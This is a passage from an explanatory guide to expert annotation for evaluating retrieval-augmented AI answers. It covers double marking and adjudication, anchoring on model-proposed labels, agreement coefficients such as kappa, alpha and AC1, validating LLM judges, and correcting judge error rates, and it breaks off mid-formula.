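Graders disagree most over the middle of a scale. In *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), TREC assessors and GPT-4o separately graded whether passages gave full, partial or no support to 6,742 sentences. Their grades differed in 44% of cases, and in five-sixths of those, one of the two grades was "partial support".

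With only two levels, a marker has to give a slightly misleading answer the same mark as a badly wrong one or a perfect one. Writing a short reason beside each mark records the difference and takes little time. Markers also need an option for cases they can't decide. In *RuleSafe-VL*, markers flag a case for a senior colleague if any label would rest on an unsupported assumption. For the invented archive, the labels "correct", "incorrect" and "refusal", with a flag for doubtful cases, would be enough.

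### Second markers and disagreements

Projects differ widely in how much work a second person repeats. *ADRA-Bank* (2025), a test of AI research assistants, had two experts work independently on every item. Kim and colleagues' study had a second marker for 1.6% to 6.1% of the marks, depending on the task. That is about as many marks as 3 to 12 questions produced on average. A sample like this gives an estimate of how reliable the marks are, but errors in the other marks remain uncorrected.

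In a small set, those errors can change the result, so having a second marker mark all 100 invented answers is worth the 23 hours it takes. A team that can double-mark only a sample should not let the markers choose it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) samples from every type of case and every score level so that rare kinds of disagreement have a chance to appear.

The two experts should finish marking before they discuss the answers. A third expert then settles their differences, a step called adjudication. In the protocol of *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, the third expert sees the original material and both experts' reasons, and the project keeps the first two sets of marks. Those marks are needed to compute how far the two experts agreed. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* also uses patterns of disagreement to improve the guidelines, and sends a question to a larger group when reasonable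 experts disagree deeply about it. If the guidelines change during marking, the experts need to revisit the marks they have already given.

Suppose two experts each mark 10 of the 100 invented answers wrongly, and their errors are independent. They would disagree on about 18 answers, which a third expert could review in about four hours at *ExpertQA*'s pace. They would both be wrong on about one. In practice, experts tend to misjudge the same difficult answers, so they would probably share more errors than that. An adjudicator who sees only disagreements would miss these errors, and should also check a random sample of the answers on which the two experts agreed.

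### Marking each stage of a medical system

Kim and colleagues used experts to find out where medical RAG systems fail. They chose 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the American medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered each question with and without retrieval, for a total of 800 answers. With retrieval, the models received the 16 passages that a biomedical search program ranked highest.

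Each question also had a list of must-have statements, 9.6 on average. Physicians had written the lists for the patients' questions, while GPT-4o extracted them from published explanations for the exam questions. The 18 markers then gave 80,502 marks:

| Stage | What they marked | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | whether each of 16 passages supports each of 1,925 must-have statements | 30,800 |
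| Selection | which of 16 passages each of 1,627 references came from | 26,032 |
| Writing: factuality | whether each statement in the answers is true | 15,970 |
| Writing: completeness | whether each of four answers contains each must-have statement | 7,700 |

Retrieval was poor. Only 22% of the passages fully or partly supported any must-have statement, and for 31% of the questions, no passage did. Together, the 16 passages covered 33% of the must-have statements (40% for patients' questions and 26% for exam questions). The lower figure for exam questions may partly reflect GPT-4o's choice of statements.

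The models then cited more of the irrelevant passages than the relevant ones. GPT-4o cited 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per answer, and Llama cited 1.2 relevant and 1.6 irrelevant. Llama also made up many references. Nearly 38% of its references matched none of the passages, and Kim and colleagues couldn't find about three-quarters of those online.

Answers with retrieval were worse on average by every measure, though often only slightly. The changes are in percentage points:

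| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no factual error | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| True statements | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with all must-have statements | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Must-have statements covered | −0.4 | −5.4 |

A developer needs to combine these scores with the marks for retrieval and selection to see what to repair. Each must-have statement then falls into one of three groups. The next table gives the share of statements in each group that the answers contained, without and with retrieval.

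| Passage supporting the statement | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
| Not retrieved | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

If an answer omits a statement that a passage supported, the error occurred in the writing; if no passage supported it, the search failed first. About two-thirds of the must-have statements had no supporting passage, so Llama's 6.5-point fall on those statements would account for roughly four of the 5.4 points it lost overall. Irrelevant passages apparently led it to leave out statements it would otherwise have written from memory. The gains in the first row are weaker evidence, because a model tends to cite passages for points it would have included anyway.

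One patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people. The search program returned passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and Llama's answer described her. The error started in retrieval, though a better model might have ignored the passages.

Kim and colleagues used the relevance marks to train a filter that removes irrelevant passages, and had the model draft an answer first and search with that draft instead of the question. On five sets of exam questions, the two changes together made Llama up to 12 points more accurate than it was without retrieval. GPT-4o improved only on the two hardest sets. Both models are far behind current ones, so the rates above are weak evidence about systems in use today, but the marking method works for any system.

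A small project can get much of the same information with little work. If the expert has noted which passages answer each question, a program can check whether those passages were in the prompt for each of A's ten failures. An answer of "15 days" is a retrieval fault if section 19 was missing from the prompt, and a writing fault if it was there.

### Why 80,502 marks are still 200 questions

The marks for one question are not independent. When the search program misunderstood "poison ivy", that one mistake could produce 16 irrelevant passages, and markers compared each passage with every must-have statement for the question. An average question receives 154 marks at the retrieval stage alone. These marks give a detailed picture of one search but very little evidence of how the next question would go.

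The large total therefore makes the study's main results less certain than it suggests. GPT-4o's 6-point drop in answers without a factual error is a net change of 12 answers out of 200. Llama's 1-point drop is two answers, and the 2.5-point drops in complete answers are five each. A different 200 questions could easily have reversed the smaller differences. More marks per question make the diagnosis finer, and only more questions make it more general. (Intervals for such grouped data have to treat the question as the unit.)

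### Correcting a model's marks

A language model can propose a mark for the expert to confirm or change. This could save time, but people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring.

The TREC 2024 experiment is the closest test for RAG answers. Assessors graded how well the first cited passage supported each sentence in answers from 45 systems on 36 topics. They graded 22 topics from scratch. On the other 14, which had 4,165 sentence-passage pairs, they saw GPT-4o's grade and could correct it. Thakur and colleagues report that assessors and GPT-4o gave the same grade in 56% of cases when assessors worked from scratch and 72% when they saw GPT-4o's grade.

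| Grades by assessor and GPT-4o | From scratch | Correcting proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Same grade | 56.0% | 72.1% |
| Different, one of them "partial" | 36.6% | 20.4% |
| One "full", the other "none" | 7.4% | 7.6% |

All of the increase in agreement came from borderline cases. Assessors plainly contradicted GPT-4o as often when they saw its grades as when they graded from scratch, but they accepted many more of its grades when the choice involved "partial support". Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would proposals that alerted assessors to details they had missed, or 14 topics that were easier to grade. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the two conditions used different topics.

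The assessors did miss details. Another person regraded 537 of their disagreements with GPT-4o from scratch. This person sided with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the assessor in 31% where the assessor had also worked from scratch, and in 52% and 37% where the assessor had seen a proposal. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors overlooked evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes seemed to rely on what they already knew about the topic. So some of the assessors' agreement with the proposals was probably justified. But the regrading was one person's view and covered only disagreements, so it can't show how often assessors accepted a wrong proposal.

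Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a cleaner test of anchoring, though with crowd workers rather than experts. Their 410 participants labelled the themes in quotes from community conversations, with the same 200 quotes in each condition. The majority chose the same labels as GPT-4 40% of the time when people worked alone and 81% to 87% of the time when they saw its suggestions. GPT-4's score rose from 0.47 against the labels people chose alone to 0.79 against the labels they chose after seeing its suggestions, although its own labels were the same. Labelling themes is more a matter of opinion than judging support, and experts may resist suggestions better, so the effect on expert marks could be much smaller.

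Proposals don't reliably save time either. Participants in Schroeder and colleagues' study were no faster with proposals, though they also had to rate them. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), a study of linguistic annotation, people accepted only 6.6% of the proposals unchanged and saved little time. By contrast, two annotators in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) took about 50% longer to label emotions when they couldn't see the model's labels, and agreed only slightly less. They had no written guidelines, which probably made it easy to approve whatever label the model gave.

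Reviewers can use a model's marks with less anchoring. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) shows them two conflicting model outputs, so they have no single suggestion to accept. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) reveals the model's label only after the annotator makes a first judgment. Routine human labels in that project were usually right but often missed about half of the labels that applied, at least where people and the model disagreed, so a second look was worthwhile.

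The second method suits the invented archive. Each expert marks an answer, then sees the model's mark and may revise their own. The project stores the expert's first and final marks. This method saves no time on the first reading, but the model can't influence the first marks. If the team later wants to know how well that model marks answers, it has to compare the model's marks with those first marks, or with an adjudication by someone who hasn't seen the model's marks.

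## Agreement between experts

Suppose two experts independently marked system A's 50 answers in the invented example. They agreed that 38 were correct and 6 were incorrect. They disagreed on the other 6, with each expert accepting 3 that the other rejected. A third expert then accepted 2 of those 6, which gives A its score of 40.

Raw agreement is the share of answers that both experts marked the same way, here (38 + 6)/50 = 88%. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even when nobody reads the answers. Each expert marked 41 of the 50 answers (82%) as correct. Two people who marked answers at random, choosing "correct" at this rate, would both choose "correct" for 0.82 × 0.82 = 67% of the answers and "incorrect" for 0.18 × 0.18 = 3%, so they would agree on about 70%.

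### Correcting for chance

Most measures of inter-rater agreement therefore compare the observed agreement with an estimate of what chance would produce. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *o* is the raw agreement, and *e* is the agreement expected if each expert marked answers "correct" at random, at their own observed rate. In the example, κ = (0.88 − 0.705) / (1 − 0.705) = 0.59. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals the agreement expected by chance, and negative when it is lower.

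Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is the probability that two marks drawn at random from all the marks, regardless of expert, differ. The two experts gave 82 "correct" and 18 "incorrect" marks, so this probability is 2 × 82 × 18 / (100 × 99) = 0.298, and α = 1 − 0.12/0.298 = 0.60. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that, with complete data, alpha differs from a kappa based on pooled marks only by a small-sample correction. Alpha has the advantage of also working with more than two experts and with missing marks.

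The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a third coefficient, AC1. It has the same formula as kappa but a different *e*. Gwet assumes that experts guess only on hard cases, and estimates how often they guess from how evenly the labels are split. With two labels, and *p* as the average share of "correct" marks,

*e* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 2 × 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.295.

AC1 is then (0.88 − 0.295) / (1 − 0.295) = 0.83.

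| Measure | Suitable marks | Experts | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | any labels | two or more | 0.88 |
| Cohen's kappa | unordered labels, or ordered ones with weights | two, who both mark every answer | 0.59 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | labels, ordered scales, numbers or sets of labels | any number, even with missing marks | 0.60 |
| Gwet's AC1 | unordered labels (AC2 for ordered ones) | two or more | 0.83 |
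| Intraclass correlation | numerical scores | two or more | – |

On an ordered scale, a small disagreement between raters should count for less than a large one. In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) had two people rate the relevance of answers as 0, 0.5 or 1. Their weighted kappa gives full credit for identical ratings, half credit for adjacent ones, and none when one person chose 0 and the other 1.

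The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores, such as the points from a rubric. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between experts + remaining variance)

If one expert gives four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8 points and another gives them 3, 5, 7 and 9, the ICC is 0.93. A common variant leaves out the variance between experts and gives a perfect 1, because the second expert is always one point more generous. This variant is appropriate if the same experts mark every answer from both systems, since a constant difference between experts then doesn't affect the comparison. If different experts mark different answers, the full version is appropriate. Researchers should therefore state which version they used.

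Experts sometimes tick every kind of error an answer contains. Alpha can handle such sets of labels, but a long checklist makes agreement look better than it is. Menzner and Leidner illustrate this with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. People may dispute which one they see, but they all agree that it shows no other animal, so each irrelevant animal on a checklist raises their raw agreement.

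### The same 88% with three different kappas

Kappa depends heavily on prevalence, which here is the share of answers the experts mark as correct. In each row of the next table, two experts mark 50 answers and disagree on six, with each expert marking three of those six as correct.

| Both correct | Both incorrect | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
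| 38 | 6 | 88% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 44 | 0 | 88% | −0.06 | 0.86 |

Kappa, much like alpha, equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the expected disagreement. The observed disagreement is 12% in every row, but the expected disagreement falls from 50% to 30% to 11% as "correct" becomes more common, so kappa falls too.

Equally careful experts can have a much lower kappa when the system they are testing is better. Suppose two experts each mislabel 6.4% of the answers at random. They will agree on about 88% of the answers no matter how good the system is, but their kappa will be about 0.76 if the system is right half the time and close to 0 if it is almost always right.

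In AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, Gwet criticizes kappa for calculating expected agreement as if every classification were independent of the case. Gwet argues that experts classify textbook cases for good reasons and guess only when in doubt. In one example, two clinicians sorted patients' back pain into three types and agreed on 65% of the patients. Kappa is 0.32, while Gwet's AC1 is 0.53.

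Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, argue that kappa should depend on prevalence because agreement is easier to reach when one label dominates. If two experts each mark 90% of the answers correct, they must agree on at least 80%, even if they never reject the same answer. In this worst case, kappa is −0.11 but AC1 is 0.76. AC1 would be slightly higher, at 0.78, for two people who each marked 90% of the answers correct at random, because its chance-agreement term *e* is the rate at which they would disagree, not agree. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* adds that this *e* can never exceed 0.5, even if some of the markers classify at random.

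Kraemer and colleagues, quoted in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), say that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the cases are very similar. The ICC also falls when all the answers are about equally good, because there is little difference between them for the experts to detect.

A large simulation's apparent support for AC1 depends on the choice of benchmark. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compared coefficients on a million two-by-two tables and found that AC1 performed well and kappa poorly. The benchmark was Holley and Guilford's *G*, which is twice the raw agreement minus 1 and so ignores prevalence. Anyone who thinks prevalence should matter would reject this benchmark.

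Gwet's premise that experts guess only on hard cases is plausible, but the estimate of how often they guess is implausibly high. The formula implies that at least one expert guessed on 59% of the invented answers. Two experts agree by luck half the time when either guesses, so they should have disagreed on about 30% of these answers, but they disagreed on only 12%. Vach and Gerke have the stronger argument if the purpose is to show that experts can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In one document studied by Rehman and colleagues, a model and two people checked whether statements were supported, and they agreed on about 93% of them on average. AC1 was 0.93, but kappa was −0.01 because the model and the people rarely flagged the same statements. A developer who relied on that AC1 would have thought that the model could find unsupported statements.

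Kappa still can't show where experts disagree, so it helps to calculate agreement separately for each label. For the invented answers, when one expert marks an answer correct, the other does too in 38 of 41 cases (93%). For "incorrect", the figure is 6 of 9 (67%). The experts are much less reliable about A's failures than about its successes. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, and publishing the raw agreement and the prevalence of each label with it. With only two labels, a project can publish the four counts (38, 6, 3 and 3), from which a reader can compute any of these coefficients.

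### How uncertain is a kappa from 50 answers?

A simple standard error for kappa is

√(*o*(1 − *o*) / *n*) / (1 − *e*),

where *n* is the number of answers. For the example it is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 50) / 0.295 = 0.156. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 0.59, from about 0.29 to 0.90. Fifty answers therefore can't distinguish mediocre agreement from excellent agreement. If one expert had accepted just one more of the split answers, kappa would have been 0.65.

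With 200 answers and the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.44 to 0.75. The formula is approximate, partly because it treats *e* as known. A bootstrap is usually better. A program repeatedly draws as many answers as there are in the sample, with replacement, and recalculates kappa each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the experts also mark system B's answers, the program should draw questions rather than answers and keep both answers to a question together, because a difficult question can cause disagreement about both.

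### Published figures

Magesh and colleagues took a random sample of 48 answers from legal research tools, balanced across tools and question types, and had a fourth person re-mark them using only the written criteria. The labels were "accurate", "incomplete" and "hallucinated". This person agreed with the original marks in 85.4% of cases, less often than the invented experts, but kappa was higher, at 0.77, because much less agreement was expected by chance (only about 37%, as implied by the published figures). The simple formula gives an interval for kappa of about 0.61 to 0.93.

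| Study | What people marked | Items marked twice | Raw agreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | outcome of a legal answer | 48 | 85.4% | κ = 0.77 |
| Kim and colleagues | which passage a reference came from | 416 | – | α = 0.93 |
| Kim and colleagues | whether a passage supports a statement | 1,280 | – | α = 0.76 |
| Kim and colleagues | whether an answer contains a statement | 328 | – | α = 0.74 |
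| Kim and colleagues | whether a statement is true | 972 | – | α = 0.51 |
| Rehman and colleagues, anatomy | whether a passage is useful | 150 | 96.7% | κ = 0.93 |
| Rehman and colleagues, anatomy | whether the passages support a statement | 131 | 95.4% | κ = 0.60 |
| Rehman and colleagues, *Alice* | whether the passages support a reference statement | 30 | 96.7% | κ = 0 |
| Rehman and colleagues, anatomy | relevance of an answer | 30 | 100% | κ undefined |

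Rehman and colleagues' results show how prevalence affects kappa in real data, because the same two people did all the marking. On questions about an anatomy textbook, their raw agreement on whether passages were useful was almost the same as on whether statements were supported, but kappa was 0.93 for the passages and 0.60 for the statements. Both labels were common among the passages, whereas nearly all the statements were supported.

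The kappa of 0 comes from questions about *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. One person marked all 30 reference statements as supported and the other marked 29. Expected agreement is then 1 × 29/30, which equals the raw agreement, so kappa is 0 despite only one disagreement. When both people gave every answer the top rating for relevance, raw and expected agreement were both 1, so kappa was 0/0 and therefore undefined. Such lopsided marks were likely because every question had an answer in the document.

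In Kim and colleagues' study, agreement depended strongly on the task. Alpha was 0.93 for deciding which passage a reference came from, which is mostly a matter of comparing titles, sources and text. It was 0.51 for deciding whether a medical statement is true, which requires knowledge that differs between clinicians. The rarity of false statements probably also lowered the second alpha. The study's other results suggest that roughly 93% of the statements were true, in which case an alpha of 0.51 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 94%.

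The 95% interval for that alpha runs from 0.37 to 0.64, which is wide for 972 statements. It may still be too narrow if the bootstrap resampled individual statements instead of questions, because the marks for one question are not independent.

In a pilot by Ji and colleagues, annotators agreed little on the overall correctness and completeness of long medical answers. Ji and colleagues left these ratings out of their main results and attributed the low agreement to the subjectivity of the task, but unclear guidelines could also have caused it. They report a kappa of 0.67 for the quality of the claims that a model had extracted from the answers. In Bologna and colleagues' study, physicians reached an agreement of 0.74 on the correctness of whole answers, so low agreement isn't inevitable.

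### Does moderate agreement leave comparisons intact?

Kim and colleagues argue that their comparison of answers with and without retrieval is reliable despite the moderate agreement on truth, because a single annotator marked all four answers to each question. In their view, the relative results are reliable even if the absolute level of the marks is uncertain.

This design cancels out an expert's general strictness. But the argument works only if experts differ mainly in that strictness. Alpha can't show whether they do, because it combines disagreement from constant strictness with disagreement from errors about individual statements. Kim and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in knowledge and experience, which vary from one statement to the next. A clinician who is wrong about a drug dose makes the same error in judging both answers only if both mention the dose. Otherwise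 the error affects only one system.

Strictness must also affect both kinds of answer equally. Kim and colleagues told annotators to mark unverifiable claims as false. An answer based on retrieved studies may contain more details that a clinician doesn't know and can't easily check. A cautious annotator would then penalise retrieval more, and marking all four answers would not remove this bias. The bias could instead favour retrieval if annotators trusted statements more because they had a citation. Nobody has tested either possibility on these answers.

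Finally, the remaining annotation errors must be small compared with the differences between systems. An answer contained about 20 statements on average, so if experts disagreed on 6% of statements, a typical answer had at least one disputed statement. One is enough to decide whether the answer counts as error-free, so different annotators could easily have reversed Llama's drop of two error-free answers with retrieval. Annotation errors are unlikely to have created all of GPT-4o's drop of 12, because errors that are equally common for both systems make a real difference look smaller on average.

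The argument therefore holds if each expert is equally strict with every answer, but it doesn't cover the other errors. Two experts could test it by each marking all four answers to every question in a sample. Each expert's marks would give a difference between the answers with and without retrieval, and the comparison depends on how closely the two experts' differences agree.

### Thresholds

Researchers often describe an agreement coefficient in words, most commonly using Landis and Koch's scale. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their divisions were arbitrary. McHugh proposed a stricter scale.

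| Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21–0.40 | fair | minimal |
| 0.41–0.60 | moderate | weak |
| 0.61–0.80 | substantial | moderate |
| 0.81–1.00 | almost perfect | strong, or almost perfect above 0.90 |

McHugh's ranges start 0.01 lower in some rows. Krippendorff suggested drawing firm conclusions only from values above 0.80, and tentative conclusions from values of at least 0.67.

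According to *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, McHugh favors the stricter scale because calling 61% agreement "substantial" is misleading in a clinical laboratory, where a 40% error rate would be serious. That is a good objection to a raw agreement of 61%, but a kappa of 0.61 doesn't mean that raters agree 61% of the time. The invented experts, for example, have a kappa of 0.59 and disagree on only 12% of the answers.

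Landis and Koch's labels are least useful for small sets. The interval from 0.29 to 0.90 runs from "fair" to "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke also warn against using these labels for AC1, which is usually higher than kappa. Agreement on the invented marks would be "moderate" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1, so a researcher who chose the coefficient afterwards could pick the one with the more favourable label.

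The level of agreement needed depends on the decision. If B had answered only 15 questions correctly instead of 35, A would clearly be better even if the experts agreed weakly. But A leads by five answers, and the experts disagree on six of A's answers alone, so they need to resolve each disagreement, however high their kappa is.

### Careless errors and real disagreements

Agreement coefficients do not distinguish careless errors from considered differences of opinion. Menzner and Leidner attribute some disagreement to lapses of concentration or unclear guidelines, but point out that in subjective tasks it can also reflect genuine differences in interpretation, which are worth recording.

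The experts' reasons usually show whether a disagreement comes from a mistake or a difference in judgement. Suppose the two invented experts finish marking and then read each other's reasons for the six answers they marked differently. In five cases, one of them notices their own mistake, such as overlooking an exception in the statute, and withdraws the mark. Two of these answers turn out to be correct and three incorrect. In the sixth case, neither expert has misread anything, but they still disagree about whether losing a chance at a job is a harm under section 19.

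More care would have prevented the first five disagreements, but not the sixth. A third expert can mark that answer, but this only adds another opinion. A has 40 correct answers if the sixth counts as incorrect and 41 if correct, and the report on the test should give both figures and explain the legal dispute.

Higher agreement between experts isn't always an improvement. If experts disagree about whether a lost chance at a job counts as harm, a project could add a rule that it always does, and they would then agree. The rule makes their marks consistent, which helps when comparing systems, but the legal question remains unsettled. A reader who sees only the higher kappa would not know that the project had chosen one answer to that question.

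### What marking errors do to a system's score

Where the two experts disagreed on an answer that has a definite correct mark, one of them was wrong. If all six disagreements were of this kind, the experts made at least six errors in their 100 marks. This count leaves out any answers that both experts marked incorrectly.

Random marking errors lower a good system's score. Suppose system A answers 40 of 50 questions correctly and an expert mislabels 6.4% of all answers at random. On average, the expert rejects 2.6 of the 40 correct answers and accepts 0.6 of the 10 incorrect ones, so A scores about 38. System B, with 35 correct answers, scores about 33.7. A's average lead shrinks from 5 answers to 4.4, and its lead in any one round of marking may differ considerably from that average.

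Errors that all go in one direction can distort a system's score more than errors that offset each other, with little change in kappa. In the invented example, each expert accepts three of the six disputed answers, so both give A 41 correct answers. If the first expert had accepted all six and the second had rejected them all, A would have 44 correct answers (88%) according to the first and 38 (76%) according to the second. Raw agreement would still be 88%, and kappa would rise slightly, from 0.59 to 0.60. *The kappa statistic in reliability studies* (2005) lists this kind of difference between markers, called bias, among the factors that influence kappa. Publishing each expert's total for each system reveals this bias.

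Agreement coefficients can't detect an error that the experts share. If the reference answer to the hiring question gave a 15-day deadline and didn't mention section 19, two experts who relied on it would both accept the wrong deadline. They would agree perfectly, and someone would find the mistake only by checking the statute.

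## Using a language model as judge beside a few expert labels

An expert needs about 23 hours to mark the 100 invented answers once. Judging a long report cost 27 cents on average in *DRBench Pro*, and at that price an LLM judge could mark 500 more answers for $135. A team might therefore use a judge to replace one of its experts, or to extend a small set of expert marks to many more answers. Both uses depend on how often the judge is wrong, and the team needs expert marks to find that out.

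### What a judge sees and returns

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines an LLM judge as a function

*ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *C*),

where *x* is the text under evaluation, *C* is the context that the developers supply and *ŷ* is the verdict. For the invented archive, *x* might be one answer, and *C* the question, the marking instructions and the expert's reference answer. A judge of grounding would also need the cited passages. The verdict can be a label such as "correct", a number on a scale or a preference between two answers. Developers often ask for a written reason as well.

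Under this definition the judge can't look anything up, so it can detect errors only from its context or training. If an answer gives 15 days and cites section 12, a judge with only the question and the answer can't find section 19. With the reference answer in its context, it only has to compare the answer's 15 days with the reference's 3 days.

### How closely judges match experts

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 134 studies and found moderate to strong alignment with human experts in many settings. Reliability varied substantially with the task, the rubric and the model, so a team can't assume that another study's figure applies to its own evaluation. Results in other fields vary just as much, from 99% accuracy for Butler and Butler's legal judge to 56% agreement between GPT-4o and the TREC assessors who labeled answers from scratch.

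High agreement can also mean little. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of how judges and clinicians rate the completeness of medical answers, cites a 2025 test on 270 medical questions in which five open-source models marked eight aspects of safety. Their raw agreement with human annotators ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. If few answers had a particular fault, even a judge that never reported it would score near the top of this range. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* treats as an open question whether judges can replicate skilled clinical judgement of completeness.

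*EuroExec* (2026), a test on decisions that European executives face, found that a leading model used as a judge had the biases that earlier studies had described. It concludes that human evaluation is best for open-ended tasks, though it tried only one model judge. It also says that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that an organisation testing a new model later may no longer have access to the same experts. A team can rerun a model judge on new systems for as long as the provider offers the same version.

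### Testing whether a judge can replace an expert

Whether a given level of agreement is good enough depends on how often experts agree with each other. A judge that matches an expert on 85% of answers is poor if two experts match on 98%, but good if they match on 80%. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore ask whether the judge represents a panel of experts about as well as a member of the panel does. Their test works as follows:

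1. At least three experts and the judge mark the same random sample of answers.
2. The researchers leave out one expert. For each answer, they compute how many of the remaining experts agree with the judge, and how many agree with the expert they left out.
3. They count the share of answers on which the judge does at least as well as this expert, and the share on which the expert does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
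4. A statistical test checks whether the judge's share exceeds the expert's share minus an allowance *ε*, which reflects the cost of human marking. Calderon and colleagues set *ε* to 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. They repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

Suppose three lawyers mark an answer as correct, correct and incorrect, and the judge marks it as correct. If we leave out the third lawyer, the judge agrees with both remaining lawyers and the third lawyer agrees with neither, so the judge does better. If we leave out the first lawyer, the judge and that lawyer each agree with one of the remaining two, so they tie.

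With this allowance, a judge can pass while being somewhat worse than the experts. If the judge does at least as well as the expert on 80% of the answers, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 90%, the judge is 10 points behind but will still pass at an *ε* of 0.2, given enough answers. In most of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, 50 to 100 items were enough at an *ε* of 0.2, while the stricter *ε* of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150.

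Experts marked three of the datasets. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed when judging the emotional support that chatbots give to queer youth. No model passed when comparing chatbot conversations, and none passed when rating summaries until the prompt included four marked examples. All of these models are now old, so the results are better evidence of how much the task matters than of what model judges can do today.

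A successor, *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026), needs at least three human labels per item but does not require the same people to label every item. It tests whether a panel would agree noticeably less if the judge replaced one of its members. The test is a bootstrap in which each repetition draws a sample of the items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the judge's label, and computes Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement.

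The allowed fall in alpha depends on how much people disagree. By default, swapping in the judge may increase disagreement by 10%. If people's alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by 0.04. The judge passes if the fall stays within this limit in at least 95% of the repetitions. About 100 items are often enough. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2. They tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with one standard prompting method, and in 95 with the best method for each judge. The outcome depended mainly on the dataset.

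The invented archive can't use either test yet, because two experts marked every answer but the third marked only those they disagreed on. Having the third mark all 100 would take another 23 hours, which makes sense only if the judge will later mark many more answers. Even a judge that passes may favour one system, since both tests pool all the items. It resembles an expert, but the score it gives a system can still be several points off.

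Teams that only want to know how closely a judge's scores track an expert's can use fewer expert labels. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) first have other language models score all the texts. They then draw 20 random subsets and send the experts the one in which the judge's agreement with these models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. This matched the accuracy of random selection with 32.5% fewer expert labels and saved $1,041.67 in a medical example. However, the subset is chosen to estimate agreement well, while the corrections described next need a random sample.

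### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Instead of asking whether a judge is good enough to replace an expert, a team can measure its errors and correct for them. In the invented example, a judge marks the 50 answers from system A that the experts have already marked:

| Experts' mark | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Incorrect | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 39 | 11 | 50 |

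The judge's sensitivity *Se*, the share of correct answers it accepts, is 36/40 = 0.90. Its specificity *Sp*, the share of incorrect answers it rejects, is 7/10 = 0.70. The team then has A answer 500 more questions from the same population, and the judge accepts 390 of these answers, or 78%.

Let *θ* be the true share of correct answers. The judge accepts a share *Se* of the correct answers and wrongly accepts a share 1 − *Sp* of the others, so the total share it accepts is

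*p* = *Se* × *θ* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *θ*).

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) = (0.78 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 80%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. The correction works only if *Se* + *Sp* is greater than 1, meaning the judge accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones.

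The judge's uncorrected 78% is close to 80% only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out for system A. The same judge would accept 60% of the answers from a system that is right half the time, and 87% from one that is right 95% of the time. It overrates systems that are right less than 75% of the time and underrates those that are right more often. If its error rates were the same for system B, which is right 70% of the time, it would accept 72% of B's answers, and A's measured lead would be six points instead of ten. In Lee and colleagues' simulations of a judge with the same error rates, intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true value, except when that value was near 75%. Intervals around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time.

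The correction has a cost in precision. With *n* answers that only the judge has marked, and *m*₁ correct and *m*₀ incorrect answers that the experts have marked too, the variance of the estimate is approximately

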